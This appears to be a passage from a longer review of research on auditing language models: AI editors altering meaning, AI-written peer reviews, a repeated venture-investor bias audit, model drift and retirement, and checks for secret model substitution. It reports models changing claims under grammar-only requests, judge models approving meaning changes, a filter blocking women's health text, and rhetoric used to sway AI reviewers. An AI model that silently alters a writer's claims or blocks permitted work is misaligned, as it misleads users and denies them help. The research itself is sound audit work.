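*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to compare AI revisions with human ones. The researchers started with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had received feedback from an expert and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completing the essay and expanding it. They ran each instruction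 with and without the expert's feedback. They placed every draft on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the map with no human essays. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models change the meaning of human writing even when the user asks only for grammar corrections.

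The evidence is strong for general revision and much weaker for grammar. Without the expert's feedback, the grammar instruction moved essays by 0.039 with Gemini and 0.051 with GPT-5-mini. The "minimal" instruction moved them by 0.347 and 0.240, but it was worded as a request to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which isn't a minimal edit. With a second embedding program, adding the feedback roughly tripled the grammar shifts, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The experts had commented on claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that followed their advice would change the content. The human comparison has a similar problem, because the students were revising their arguments in response to feedback and nobody made a grammar-only edit by hand.

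Distance on such a map can show that one set of edits moved texts further than another, or pushed them all in one direction, but not which claim changed or whether the author would object. In one of the paper's examples, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude, asked to revise for grammar, dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason using only a few words, most of them already in the sentence.

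Researchers can also interpret similar measurements in opposite ways. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three newer models rewrite 300 personal stories and compared the versions using one of the same embedding programs. The average similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the models had changed the style and kept the content. Abdulhai and colleagues had compared the models' changes with human revisions, which makes the changes look large, whereas almost any rewrite looks faithful when compared with unrelated stories. Neither study sets a threshold for when the meaning has changed.

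### Small edits that change a claim

Scientific editing needs a stricter standard. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of programs that predict whether a paper will be accepted, defines an edit as presentation-only if it preserves the claims, their strength and scope, and all numbers, citations and attributions. Under this definition, changing "may" to "will" is not presentation-only, even if an embedding program scores the two sentences as highly similar.

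Language models can check edits against such a standard, but they easily miss a change in meaning when the surrounding text is also reworded. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) made one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 passages, for example turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the original meaning under three conditions. In the first, nothing else had changed. In the second, an AI had reworded everything except the altered sentence. In the third, the models received the reworded passage with a short checklist of things to compare, such as certainty, frequency and scope. Because every passage contained a change in meaning, every approval in the table is a mistake.

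| Judge model | Planted change alone | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges were much more likely to approve the same altered sentence when the text around it had also changed, as it usually has after an AI edit. DeepSeek approved one passage while noting a "minor" shift from "often" to "always". Every judge did better with the checklist, but Kaliutau did not test whether it also made them reject good paraphrases. The only acceptable edit in the experiment was an added heading, and GLM rejected about 10% of those when using the checklist. Rewording the surrounding text also introduced other possible changes of meaning in 20 of the 24 passages Kaliutau reviewed, so some of the extra approvals may have occurred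 because the task was harder, not just more distracting.

The wording of a request affects how often an editing tool changes claims. In a small test with invented paragraphs, *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports that two models strengthened or altered the claims in all 45 cases when asked to make a cautious paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". That request invites exaggeration, but rules against exaggeration only reduced the rate to about 60%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* identifies three prompt features that lead models to add new content when polishing a peer review: attaching the paper under review, not asking the model to preserve the content, and setting a word limit longer than the draft. An audit that tests one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the tool edits when a user phrases the request differently.

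### Peer reviews at ICLR 2026

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for changes in professional writing, using peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) had already reported that his company's detector labelled 15,899 of these reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that AI wrote or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four earlier AI conferences. The two results don't show a trend because the earlier estimate is a share of text, not of reviews.

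For each of about 9,000 papers, Abdulhai and colleagues compared one review labelled human with one labelled AI. They report in their summary that the AI reviews' scores were a full point higher on average, but the averages in their results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 10. About 17% of human reviews named clarity as a strength and 14% as a weakness, compared with 12% and 6% of AI reviews. The AI reviews more often discussed reproducibility and scalability.

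Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that reviewers who had a chatbot write their reviews got better papers. But these reviewers may also differ from their colleagues in expertise, haste or generosity, and might have given different scores anyway. The AI labels are also uncertain. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that Pangram labelled as "AI" about 3% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and over 90% of reviews that a model had expanded from a human reviewer's main points, even though the judgement of the paper in the expanded reviews was largely human.

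Emi argues that if reviewers used AI only to rephrase their opinions, AI and human reviews would have the same average score, so the higher scores of AI reviews mean that reviewers are also outsourcing their judgement. This assumes that reviewers who use AI are otherwise similar to those who don't. The gap is much larger in experiments where AI does the whole review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had two models review 60 ICLR papers and got average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Many of the reviewers who used AI may therefore have chosen their own scores. The larger gap could also be due to the prompt. According to *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five models all scored papers higher than humans did under a standard prompt, but three of them scored lower under a strict one.

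A higher score is not necessarily wrong. Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted the conference's final decisions better than AI scores did. But most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, so the human average was less noisy and probably influenced the decision more.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that ICLR forbade it and that reviewers therefore had a reason to be careful. The finding is reasonable evidence that AI-labelled reviews differ from human ones, but it cannot show what happens to a reviewer's opinion when a tool edits the text.

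### Markers of World English varieties

An editing tool can also treat groups of writers differently. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, tested whether models remove expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They listed 108 such markers, including "do the needful" (do what is necessary), the polite "kindly" and the Singaporean particle "lah". They then had five small open-weight models edit 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles under three prompts. Their measure is the share of markers that disappear:

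erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) ÷ markers in the original

If an email has three markers and the edited version keeps one, the rate is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

The paper's headline figure is an average loss rate of 10.26%, but when the prompt asked the models to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, they removed 53.1% of all the markers. The average is probably lower because it includes many texts with no markers to lose. The collection has 951 texts in the three varieties and only 624 markers, so at least a third of the texts contain none, although the paper reports selecting texts with at least one. The 53.1% figure is the better guide to how often markers are lost. Losses were highest for expressions of politeness and social relations, at 71.5%, followed by grammatical constructions at 56.3% and vocabulary at 37.1%.

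Similarity scores did not reveal these losses. Mistral-7B had the highest average similarity to the originals, 0.857, but also the highest average erasure rate, 20.5%. Qwen3-8B had the lowest erasure rate, 3.5%, but its similarity was only 0.589, so it probably changed the texts a lot in other ways. An auditor who ranked the models by erasure alone would put Qwen3-8B first without knowing whether it had edited well.

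Asking the models to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the average erasure rate by 29%. Some of that gain was superficial, since with Mistral-7B, cases in which a word survived but lost its social meaning rose from 8% to 23%. Van Nuenen found a similar limit with larger commercial models. Asking them to keep the author's voice reduced stylistic changes by 32%, but most of the changes still went in the same direction.

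As a measure of bias, the erasure rate lacks a comparison group. Navneet and colleagues included American texts but had no list of American expressions, so they could not test whether "touch base" survives more often than "do the needful". They also didn't ask speakers of the three varieties to judge the edits. Some writers would be glad to lose "discuss about" from a journal article, while others would feel that deleting "respected sir" made them sound rude. The erasure rate counts both deletions the same way, though only the writer can decide whether a phrase should have stayed.

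### Obstacles to auditing an editor

Unpublished manuscripts are the most realistic test material and the hardest to get. They may contain confidential data, and their authors do not want others to read them before publication. For this reason, Lingard and colleagues used only introductions and discussions, leaving out the methods and results, where a changed number or qualifier can do the most damage. Published articles are a poor substitute because someone has usually edited them already. Much of the research above therefore relies on student essays, emails, personal stories or invented paragraphs.

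August and colleagues protected their two authors by using the university's private service, U-M GPT, so they did not test the ChatGPT that most researchers use. To check the difference, they invented a paragraph and had both versions edit it on the same day, then ran it through U-M GPT again. The two products' edits differed about as much as U-M GPT's two attempts did. That is reassuring, but one paragraph cannot show whether the products handle longer or more sensitive texts alike. Editing tools also do not always disclose which model they run, so a later team may be unable to repeat the test.

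The private service, U-M GPT, also blocked sample paragraphs in the pilot study because its content filter reacted to words about women's health, including anatomy and pregnancy. A tool that rejects the manuscript is useless to a researcher in reproductive health, however good its edits are. Auditors should count blocked texts as failures, because dropping them from the sample would overstate how well the tool works for these researchers. August and colleagues attribute this barrier to ChatGPT, but the public product may filter different words.

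A sentence can have several good edits, so an auditor cannot score a tool against a single correct answer. Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a chatbot to write an essay found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but were about equally satisfied. August and colleagues recommend larger samples and outside reviewers to classify the edits. The reviewers should also not know which editor made each change, and the manuscript's author should check for changes of meaning, because only the author can be sure what an unclear sentence was meant to say.

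## One bias audit repeated over thirteen months

Most auditors test a system once, as August and colleagues did with their editing tools, so they cannot tell how long their results stay true. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same bias test three times between September 2025 and October 2026, using models from five providers in the role of venture investors. The models favoured founders from elite universities in every round. But a year after the first round, only one of the four models tested in that round was still available under the same name and by the same route, and that model's preferences had shifted.

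### One pitch and 216 founders

In each request, Facchini told a model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. As in the paired tests on hiring, the pitch stayed the same while the founder changed. Facchini used 36 names, three for women and three for men in each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the resulting 216 founders 25 times, for 5,400 requests per pitch.

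| Round | Models | Pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| September 14, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| October 18–19, 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |
| Total | | | 248,400 |

The third round repeated the original pitch and added five for other businesses, such as delivery software and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes.

Facchini measures each preference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' average amounts by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts vary:

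d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) ÷ standard deviation

A rejected founder counts as zero euros. In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average, and its amounts had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair, since a degree may give an investor useful information. The study needed an effect large enough to track over time and present in every model.

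### The four original models a year later

On May 14, 2026, Together AI stopped offering DeepSeek-V3.1 through the type of access Facchini had used for the study. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on May 31, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Only GPT-4.1 remained available. Facchini had requested a dated snapshot of it, a fixed version OpenAI offers to customers who don't want their model to change, and sent that snapshot the same prompts a year later. The table shows the nine effects the audit measured. Positive numbers mean the first group named received more money.

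| Effect in GPT-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma over White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish over White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese over White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx over White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
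| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell by about a fifth, and the advantage for French names, the second-largest effect in 2025, disappeared. The elite premium barely changed between September and October 2026, which suggests that the drop over the year was more than random variation.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. If every request is treated as independent, the changes for elite universities and French names are both significant after correction for multiple tests. But requests that share a founder's name are not fully independent, and the study has only 36 names. When Facchini allowed for this, none of the nine changes was individually significant after correction. A joint test of all nine changes still gave a p-value of 0.005, but the standard formula used for it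 can produce p-values that are too low when there are few names. Facchini reports the more cautious resampling method only for the individual effects. GPT-4.1's preferences probably changed, but the evidence is too weak to identify which ones with much confidence.

An equivalence test also ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite premium. A fund relying on the 2025 audit would still have been right that GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders, and roughly right about how much, but it would probably have been wrong about French founders.

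In 2025, Facchini did not save the model name that the API returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the code that requested it.

### Two kinds of drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same name and underlying model but changes how it serves the model, for example with a new safety filter, different default settings or different infrastructure. Anthropic did this on July 1, 2026, when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

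Product drift occurs when a provider replaces or retires the model behind a name, or redirects its requests to another model. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Software that requested the old model kept working but got answers from the new one. The elite premium was 0.41 in the old model and 0.61 in the new one.

The temporal validity of an audit result is how long it accurately describes what the named model returns. The September result for Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed accurate for at most 24 days. For GPT-4.1, neither the end date nor the cause of the change is known. Facchini interprets the change as version drift but cannot rule out that OpenAI replaced the model without saying so. The definition also doesn't specify how much change makes a result inaccurate. A regulator would have to set a margin, and a drop from 0.47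 to 0.37 might fall within it.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented this kind of change early. They questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the same models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. GPT-4 seemed to have lost its ability to recognise prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They argued that GPT-4 had switched from nearly always giving that answer to nearly always giving the opposite one, which is a change in behaviour rather than mathematical ability. The distinction matters less for a bias audit, which measures behaviour. If a model becomes more likely to answer yes to members of one group, they get more money even if the model's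 abilities haven't changed.

Drift does not always occur. Facchini cites a 2025 study that tested an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found their answers largely consistent.

### What the replacements did

A company whose model is no longer available often moves to the provider's newer one, so Facchini compared each original model with a successor. In the OpenAI row, both figures come from September 2026. In the other rows, the first figure comes from 2025 and the second from 2026.

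| Original and successor | Elite premium, d | Elite premium, euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two measures can change in opposite directions. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but shrank in euros, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly in standard deviations. An auditor who reports only one measure could mislead a client about whether the new model is better.

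DeepSeek's premium also shifted from how much funded founders received toward whether founders were funded at all. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. The premium across all founders more than doubled, but an auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that it shrank by about two thirds.

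The pattern of the nine effects differed significantly between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day, so in the other three pairs the effect of the new model cannot be separated from other changes during the year, and a customer who switches models after a year gets both.

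### Whether bias outlasts the evidence for it

Facchini calls the study's larger argument a theory of evidence anchoring. It depends on whether a bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. Providers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may share a bias that remains when any one of them is retired. An audit measures one model on one date. If the provider then changes that model, the evidence goes out of date even though the bias persists, and the company that has to answer for the model's decisions may not notice.

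The results fit this argument. The elite premium was positive in all 16 tests that used the original pitch, with d ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. Across the six pitches in the third round, it was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But Facchini chose the premium partly because every model showed it, which makes its persistence less surprising. The persistence of one bias is also little reason to expect another to persist. The advantage for women appeared in all 16 tests, but the advantage for French names did not last a year in any model. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names, but none of the 13 newer models did so significantly.

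The evidence about change over time is even thinner, because Facchini followed only one model, GPT-4.1, for the full year. The premium changed more in two other models in just five weeks. Although the model names stayed the same, it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol. The second change was not significant once Facchini allowed for the shared names, and that model's premium had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single test. Some of the apparent drift may just be instability. Facchini repeated each test only once and so could not estimate how much results normally vary. An open-weight model running on the researcher's own computer would have been a useful control, since no provider could have changed it.

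Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and describes those rounds as a consistency check rather than confirmation of the theory. The study covered one task, with pitches of about 60 words, and did not test whether people or models associate the 36 names with the intended groups.

### How much warning providers give

On October 29, 2026, Facchini collected 43 passages on model changes from the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The table gives the notice each company promises before retiring a generally available model.

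| Company | Promised notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | GPT-4.1 got 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date of DeepSeek-V3.1 is documented |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 3.5 months |

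In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the provider gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice, but the same page shows that it gave notice for GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026 and set the shutdown for January 14, 2027. It allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons but does not say whether either applied. On OpenAI's community forum, a developer complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". On September 29, 2026, Mistral listed two models as retiring the next day, though it may have told customers earlier by other means.

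These promises are not contractual. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of a change to a specific model, and every company reserves the right to change or discontinue its service. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately. One person classified all the passages with help from a language model, but anyone can check the public sources.

Facchini stresses that no notice period covers the full year between the first two rounds. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because a model can be available for a long time before its provider gives notice. GPT-4.1 will have been available for 21 months when it shuts down. A deployer needs enough time to audit the replacement before switching. Three months may be enough to rerun an automated test, but not always to commission a new audit and act on it. Model retirement is also a problem for researchers,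 who can no longer rerun published studies that used the retired model.

Retirement notices do not cover smaller changes. Several providers offer general names, called aliases, that automatically switch to newer models. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that an alias may expose users to "silent updates" in behaviour and price, and recommends requesting a specific version instead. Even a specific version offers limited protection. Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep its fixed versions the same, according to Facchini, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

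### Checking which model answers

An API usually returns a model name with each answer, but that name is an unverified claim by the seller. Outsiders have two main ways to check it, one suited to testing resellers and the other to testing providers.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test whether companies that resell access to other companies' models have secretly substituted cheaper ones. The researchers ask the official model for obscure facts, such as the boiling point of an uncommon chemical, and keep the questions it answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. They avoid questions about well-known facts, because most models answer them correctly, and about the most obscure facts, because the guesses are inconsistent. They then put the same questions to the reseller and count the answers that don't match.

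The official model sometimes answers the same question differently, so the test has to allow for some mismatches. When Fang and colleagues repeated 317 questions to GPT-5.4, about 5 answers changed, or 1.6%. They calculate a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, here about 4.1%, and treat it as the highest mismatch rate an honest reseller should have. They raise an alarm if a reseller with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least as many mismatches as they observed. For 317 questions, the threshold is 20 mismatches.

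Among 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models or in 28 later ones, but 44 checks without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%. Under harder conditions, it raised false alarms in 2 of 15 trials with disruptive settings and 2 of 80 with varied instructions. Resellers who substitute only some of the time are harder to catch. To be detected 95% of the time with two rounds of questions, a reseller had to divert between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the models. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of finding suitable questions.

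On six reselling platforms, 7 of 28 models failed the test, and 6 of those 7 were versions of Claude. A failure means the answers differ from the official model's, but it does not prove the reseller cheated.

The method needs a trustworthy official model for comparison, so it cannot show whether the provider itself is serving what it claims. An auditor can, however, save the answers and repeat the questions later to look for changes. When Fang and colleagues did this after 179 days, 10 of 11 models still matched, but the mismatch rate for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. The test flagged none of nine services that ran models at reduced numerical precision. Fang and colleagues count this as a strength, since an honest reseller may also reduce precision. It is a limitation for someone relying on a bias audit, because a model could give the same boiling points as before and still treat founders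 differently.

Verifiable computation can test the provider, but only if the provider cooperates. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that ties it to one model without revealing the model. As the provider answers each request, it records the scores the model gave to possible next words and commits to those too. The auditor sends requests that look ordinary and reveals their purpose only after receiving the answers. The provider must then recompute those answers with the committed model and prove how closely the two sets of scores agree. Using a different model changes the scores much more than rounding differences between chips do.

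In tests on four open-weight models, a single check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed at reduced precision. Low rates can be enough because the auditor makes many checks. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches 1% of the cheating. The chance of catching it on any one request is then 0.1%, and the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is:

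ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

Guo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 requests, because the few thousand honest answers they tested produced no false alarms. Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The prototype generated its proofs in a protected area of a processor, so an auditor has to trust that hardware. The method verifies only that a provider serves the model it committed to, so a provider that commits to a biased model and serves it will pass.

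### Keeping an audit current

Facchini proposes that every API response state which model the user requested, which model answered, and a fingerprint of the system that served it. This record would be easy to keep and would have filled the gap in the 2025 data. It would be most useful for detecting product drift. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed in five weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same, so the name alone would not have revealed the change. Facchini also says that Google's redirect does not show up in the model's response, but did not test this because the third round requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by its own name.

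A second proposal is to repeat an audit when the model changes, instead of on a fixed date as New York City's yearly cycle requires. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a deployer's software could check for one every day and automatically order a new audit when it appears. Version drift usually has no announced date, so deployers would also need to test the model regularly, with enough requests to detect small changes. With 5,400 requests per round, Facchini could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 in GPT-4.1's elite premium, if the requests count as independent. A test with a quarter as many requests would reliably detect only changes of about 0.20 or more, twice the size of the one observed.

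Regulators could also audit a provider's successive models as a family. If every model in a family favours elite founders, a deployer has good reason to test the next one for the same premium. The earlier results do not show how large that premium will be, or whether it will affect the decision to invest or the amount invested. Models in the same family can also differ in their biases, as two Llama models did in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. Auditors can therefore use family audits to decide what to test for, but a deployer still has to test the model it uses.

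A deployer that needs its audit to stay valid can also run an open-weight model on its own hardware. The model then changes only when the deployer changes it, but the deployer has to pay for the hardware and can choose only from models with public weights.

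## Research papers that rely on withdrawn or unidentified models

After a year, Facchini could repeat the bias audit on only one of the four original models. Published research has the same problem, because many papers depend on a commercial model that its provider has since shut down, and others never state exactly which model they used. Readers can still check the reasoning and any saved data, but they cannot put the same questions to the same model and compare the answers.

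When one team tried to rerun software engineering studies, missing code stopped far more of them than missing models did.

### Retirement dates in biomedical research

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often medical papers rely on withdrawn or unidentified models. The team searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for original articles from 2022 to March 2026 that mentioned terms such as "large language model" or "generative AI". The search covered 61,077 abstracts. The team used GPT-4o to find the abstracts in which researchers had applied an existing model to a biomedical task, and to extract the most specific model name given. Two people checked 50 of the results and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. Most errors were names that GPT-4o had missed, not made up.

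The team then merged different spellings of the same name and dropped names too vague to match to one model, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". They looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models, mainly on the providers' pages. This left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting one mention for each model a paper used.

Closed commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The other 10.1% were products such as Microsoft Copilot, whose makers publish no release or retirement schedule for individual versions. OpenAI's models alone accounted for 65.7%. In about 42% of mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of mentions involved a model that was already retired at publication, but for some models the share was much higher. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months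 after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that used the model appeared after the withdrawal.

The two-year limit leaves out many papers that are just as hard to rerun. The study found 2,466 papers that used GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to shut down on October 23, 2026. About 38% of them came out more than two years before that date, so the 42% excludes them. The study gives figures for 25 common models, 14 of which had retirement dates on or before December 11, 2026. Those 14 account for at least 54% of all mentions, so if the providers kept to their schedules, most mentions now refer to models that are unavailable or will be within days. GPT-4o, with 14.8% of mentions, had no announced retirement date when the researchers checked.

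The study relied on abstracts, which may say only "GPT-4" when the full paper names a dated version such as gpt-4-0613, so it cannot show how precisely researchers identify their models. It also dropped vague names, which removed some of the papers that would be hardest to reproduce. About 45% of the names that GPT-4o extracted were left out of the final count, though some of them referred to older kinds of model or to tools that are not models. The paper gives the same totals before and after limiting the count to 50 models, so it is unclear how many mentions of rarer models were left out.

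### An attempt to rerun software-engineering studies

Even before a model is retired, it may be impossible to rerun a study that used it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 papers about language models from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and only 5 of those 18 proved fit for reproduction.

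The team ran experiments from each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost approached $500. They counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within a 95% interval calculated from the new results.

| Task in the original study | Figures reproduced |
|---|---|
| Parsing log files | 25 of 32 |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two thirds |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 5 of 26 |
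| Summarising code | None |
| Translating code between programming languages | None |

No study passed completely, and Angermeir and colleagues class the first two as partly reproduced. Their test could be too strict or too lenient, depending on how much the new results varied. One log-parsing score of 0.881 failed because the reruns gave about 0.90, a difference that hardly matters. In the study of security flaws, one measure of precision ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, so a wide range of original figures would have passed.

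The failures in the last two rows are more serious. The code-summarising study proposed a new way of writing prompts, but in the reruns this method did worse than the simpler one for two of three programming languages. The translation study reported success rates of 79.9% for translations from Python and 85.5% for those from Go, but no rerun exceeded 56%. The paper did not state which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one, and they also had to rebuild the software environment. A different model version, the rebuilt environment or an error in the original study could explain the gap.

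Retired models were one of several obstacles. The table shows the problems the team encountered in the 18 papers that had looked complete. Some papers had more than one problem.

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Software version problems | 6 |
| Faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete documentation | 4 |
| Code that would not run | 2 |
| Poor error handling | 2 |
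| Discontinued outside service | 1 |

Three of the 13 papers that were unfit for reproduction had used retired models. Each also had faulty code or depended on a discontinued outside service, so restoring the models alone would probably not have made the papers reproducible.

Most of the 85 papers had failed before this stage. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to work with. Eight did not identify the model beyond a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Authors could have avoided all of these problems, but they have little control over when a provider retires a model.

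Peer review of the code did not reliably catch the faults. Some conferences award a badge to papers after reviewers judge their code complete and reusable. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with this badge did not meet its requirements a year later. They did not ask the original authors for help, which might have let them reproduce more of the studies. The low success rate applies to only two conferences and one provider.

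### Three problems with closed models

Closed models would limit research even if every author shared perfect code. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues describe three problems.

The versioning problem is that a result reliably describes only the model that produced it. This includes both kinds of drift that Facchini describes. A provider can replace or retire the model behind a name, or change how it serves the same model.

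The credit assignment problem is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a product caused a result. If a chatbot solves an arithmetic problem, the language model may have worked out the answer, or the product may have sent the problem to a calculator. The method for choosing each word from the model's probabilities can also affect the result. A study that finds one chatbot better than another has therefore compared whole products, and the better product may contain the weaker model.

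A closed model usually returns only text, but many tests need the probabilities behind it. For example, a researcher might want to test whether a model has learned that a camper without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water. With an open-weight model, the researcher can compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the next word. A closed model might answer "clothes", which does not allow that comparison. Asking it directly which of the two would work tests the ability to answer questions as well as knowledge of the physical world, and tends to favour larger models with more training in following instructions. Some APIs do return probabilities, but generally not for words that the researcher chooses.

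### What a closed model can still show

Michaelov and colleagues then work out which kinds of conclusion each problem affects:

| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Sufficient | Sufficient |
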